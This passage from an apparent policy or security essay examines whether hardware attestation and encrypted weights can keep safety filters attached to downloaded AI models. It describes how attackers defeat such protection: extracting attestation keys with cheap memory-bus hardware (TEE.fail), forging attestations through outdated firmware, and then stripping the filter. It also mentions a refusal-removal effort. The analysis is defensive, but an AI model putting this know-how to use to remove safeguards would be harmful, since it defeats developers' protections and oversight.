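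A developer could use hardware attestation to keep a model and its filter together. It would publish encrypted weights and release the key only to a chip whose attestation showed that it was running the approved software, including the filter. If users removed the filter, the chip's measurement of its software would change and it would not receive the key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes similar hardware for licensing, so that weights licensed for one device won't run on another.

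The slowdown on data-centre hardware can be small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for one with 70 billion. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation that found a substantial slowdown, especially when a server handled many requests at once. It also describes TZ-LLM, a system for phones that keeps the weights encrypted and decrypts each layer inside a protected area of the chip as the model needs it.

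Locked hardware stops the user from computing gradients or deleting the filter, but it doesn't correct the filter's mistakes. The user still has the machine and the encrypted file, and can still send prompts. Prompts that get past the filter on one machine will usually get past it on another with the same software.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Most of these systems are designed for cloud computing, where the customer doesn't trust the cloud company's software but can usually rely on its physical security. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of large models, explicitly excludes physical attacks on the hardware. With a downloaded model, the suspected attacker may own the computer and can open it up.

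In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that such an attacker can extract secret keys, including some that sign attestations. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, used a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The security website The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel's and AMD's chips encrypt this traffic, but SC Media explains that the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers could therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and they worked out the keys from these patterns.

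An attacker with a stolen signing key could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. The developer's server would then send it the decryption key for the weights, and the attacker could decrypt them and remove the filter. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors, because attackers can run AI workloads without it. Intel and AMD don't plan to issue mitigations, according to SC Media.

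Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker who can run their own code on outdated firmware, the chip's built-in software, can extract a root secret and forge attestations for any later version. A developer that required the newest firmware would still accept the forgery. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted data.

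Graphics processors have another weak point. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's system controls which programs may read the processor's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow down every calculation. That memory is harder to tap than ordinary memory because it sits in the same package as the processor, but an attacker with a forged attestation doesn't need to tap it to get the weights.

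These attacks take more skill than fine-tuning, and the hardware would probably stop most people who download a model. But as with removing GLM-5.3's refusals, only one person has to do the work and share the result. The equipment for *TEE.fail* also cost less than Anthropic spent removing those refusals. Tse and colleagues describe encrypted weights and keys held in graphics processors as promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models.

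A model released this way wouldn't be open-weight, even if anyone could download the file. Users could run it but not read or change its weights, much as apps can use Apple's on-device model only through the operating system. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study it.

### Proving which filter is running

An operator could also publish its filter and use attestation to prove to customers that its servers run that exact version. Users couldn't alter the copy on the server, but an attacker could still practise on the published version, and would know that it matched the real one.

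Apple does something similar to protect privacy. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI tasks too demanding for the phone, and Apple publishes images of the server software so that researchers can examine it. The phone checks a server's attestation before sending a request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Apple's devices did use the published protocol, but that the system departed from its documentation in several ways. The servers accepted access tokens two to five times, although each token was supposed to work only once, and they skipped a signature check that appears in the public source code.

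These faults affected access control, and the researchers didn't use them to read anyone's requests. They show that publishing and attesting to software doesn't replace testing the running system. Researchers also couldn't rebuild Apple's programs from source to confirm that they matched it, because Apple hasn't published all the code. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that customers of a hosted model cannot turn on such hardware protection or check its attestation unless the provider lets them.
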